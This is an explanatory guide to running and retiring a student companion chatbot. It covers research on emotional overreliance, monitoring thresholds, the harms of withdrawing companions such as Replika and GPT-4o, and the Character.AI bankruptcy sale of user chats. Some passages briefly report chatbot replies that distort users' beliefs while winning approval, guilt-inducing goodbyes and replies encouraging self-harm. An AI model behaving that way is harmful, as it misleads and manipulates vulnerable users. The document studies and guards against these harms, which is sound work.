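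*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations donated by 110 users of Character.AI and Replika. Five people coded 114 conversations for 14 behaviours linked to emotional overreliance. At least one behaviour appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, and visible harm appeared in 10.5%, or about 12. People who donate their chats may be unusual, and half of those with dated records had records covering less than about two and a half hours, so the 63.2% is not an estimate for all companion users. Nguyen and colleagues recommend acting on patterns that recur and combine rather than on one worrying message, which suits a team deciding when to step in.

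### Why heavy users are often lonelier

Several studies described earlier found that people who use chatbots most are lonelier. This could happen even if chatbots had no effect on loneliness. Suppose 200 of 1,000 students are lonely before a chatbot arrives. Half of the lonely students become heavy users, along with a tenth of the other 800. If the chatbot doesn't change how lonely anyone is, 100 of the 180 heavy users (56%) are lonely, compared with 12% of the other students.

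A third event, such as a breakup, can also cause both loneliness and heavy use. Following people over time does not fully solve this problem. In *Living with AI Companions*, people who used Character.AI more at the follow-up spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. The researchers measured all three at the follow-up, so they can't tell which came first. Use at the start of the study did not directly predict wellbeing a year later.

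A university can get a better answer by giving access to a random half of the students who sign up and making the rest wait a term. It should tell all of the students about the comparison and ask for their consent. Phang and colleagues also think that people in experiments on emotional wellbeing should be informed and asked for consent, which is one reason they recruited volunteers for their trial instead of using ChatGPT's ordinary users.

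### Measures that heavy use can't disguise

Approval ratings are as misleading as time spent. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated, and found that those with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, values or actions got more approval than average. Approval was well below average where users had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it, but above average where they had adopted a false belief, presumably because they hadn't noticed it was false. Regret is therefore useful only for measuring harms that people recognise, so the team also needs measures that don't depend on users' opinions of the chatbot.

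The thresholds below are judgements for a student chatbot, and the team should set its own before release.

| Measure | How to collect it | Act if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Displaced contact | Weekly hours spent with other people, compared with students still waiting for access | Users average an hour less |
| Distress at parting | "How upset do you feel when a conversation ends?" (0–100) | More than 5% answer above 70 |
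| Failed attempts to stop | "Have you tried to use it less and not managed to?" | More than 3% say yes |
| Later regret | A month later, including people who have stopped: "Do you wish you had used it less?" | More than 10% say yes |

A count from the logs of how often students say goodbye and then keep chatting for several minutes can supplement the question about stopping. Those minutes would look like success in an ordinary usage report. Some students will have remembered another question, so a person should read a sample of these chats, with the students' permission.

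Small surveys produce imprecise estimates. If 12 of 400 students (3%) say they have tried and failed to cut down, the true share could plausibly be between 1.7% and 5.2%. Frequent checks also produce false alarms. A team that tests four measures every month, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has about a 91% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, assuming the errors are independent. Requiring a measure to exceed its threshold in two consecutive months cuts that chance to roughly 10%.

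The team might first rewrite the replies that cause trouble, then close the chatbot to new users, and withdraw it only if the measures don't improve. Closing it to new users is underrated because it limits the harm without taking anything away from existing users. However, a single reply that encourages self-harm calls for action the same day.

### When a companion changes or disappears

Withdrawing a chatbot can hurt the people who rely on it most. In February 2023, the company behind Replika removed erotic role-play from the app. Users responded with something like grief, according to De Freitas and colleagues. The app still worked, but many users felt that their companion had become someone else. The company restored the feature the following month for people who had joined before the change.

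OpenAI had a similar experience with GPT-4o, which it removed from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Some users said they had lost a friend, and within days the company restored the model for paying subscribers. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. Users protested again, and some who had been relieved by the model's return lost the same companion a second time.

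A complete shutdown can be even harder. Nguyen and colleagues cite research on the closure of the companion app Soulmate. Users described losing a relationship, and some reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping.

These accounts come mostly from people who were upset enough to post online or join a study, so they don't show what share of users suffer or for how long. In OpenAI's survey of 4,076 people, heavy users reported only slightly more distress than others about changes to ChatGPT's voice or personality. This is an average, so the loss could still have been serious for a few people.

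### The sale of Character.AI

A companion chatbot can also pass to a new owner, along with what its users have told it. Character.AI's parent company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Hong reported in Fortune that the company planned to sell its platform with the private conversations from more than 21 million American accounts (*Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, 2026). The data also included location information and internal risk scores for users the company had flagged. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected.

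The first bidder for the platform was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed one day before Character.AI selected it. It offered $10 million in cash, and the proposed agreement didn't require it to keep the existing privacy protections. The court papers did not name its financial backer.

Smirks and Pangs won Character.ai's bankruptcy auction. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company's own statement, values the bid at over $32 million in "cash and other valuable consideration". The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash portion at $24.7 million. Dent's Engadget article, *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand* (2026), also reported the deal. As of 5 December 2026, the sale still needed court approval, with a hearing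 due on 7 and 8 December and completion expected around the end of the month.

The company says that adults will keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, and that the buyer will not receive under-18 accounts or their data. This addresses the most alarming part of the earlier reports but seems to leave a gap. Giella notes in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats in 2025. Someone who confided in a character at 16 and has since turned 18 now has an adult account, so those old chats might go to the buyer. The attorneys general had objected to the sale of any chats that users created as minors.

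Deleting every conversation would protect adult users' privacy from an unknown buyer, but it would also erase companions that some of them love. The fairest solution is to ask each user before transferring their data, and to delete the data of anyone who doesn't reply after several reminders. A university that buys its chatbot from a supplier should require this in the contract, because it will have little bargaining power once the supplier is bankrupt.

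### A plan for closing a student chatbot

No published trial seems to have compared ways of withdrawing a companion chatbot, so the plan below is based on the cases above and on what users could lose. Suppose the university decides to close its chatbot because students who use it are seeing less of their friends.

The team should give about eight weeks' notice of the closure and avoid exam periods and the start of a holiday. A named member of staff should write the announcement, explain the reason and give the date. The chatbot can answer questions about the closure, but the ban on making users feel guilty at goodbyes still applies, so it must not write that it will miss anyone. The harm continues during a long notice period. If the chatbot has been giving dangerous replies, the team should switch off the feature responsible at once and leave a plain version running with the crisis contacts.

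Students should be able to download their saved goals and any conversations the university has kept, in a format that needs no special software. Some will use the file to recreate the chatbot elsewhere, which the university can't prevent. Sharma and colleagues found that people in romantic relationships with an AI already kept "memory files" to preserve its identity between sessions. Wanting a record of a hard year is also a good reason to ask for the file. After the closing date, the university should delete its own copies, apart from any crisis records the counselling service must keep.

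The change can be gradual. The chatbot could stop accepting new users in the first week, move to plainer replies in the fourth, and offer only appointments and contacts in the last two weeks. The university must announce each step. If the replies became cooler without notice, a lonely student might think they had said something wrong, and the university would be secretly influencing students.

Referral matters most for the few students who will take the closure hardest. The announcement can ask students how upset they expect to be and whether a counsellor may contact them. If 3% of 2,000 users agree to a call, a 50-minute appointment for each of those 60 people would take 50 hours in total, or just over six hours a week during the notice period. The first meeting should take place before the chatbot closes, so that nobody loses one source of support while waiting for another. The university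 should then survey former users after two weeks and two months, and counsellors should call anyone who is still struggling.
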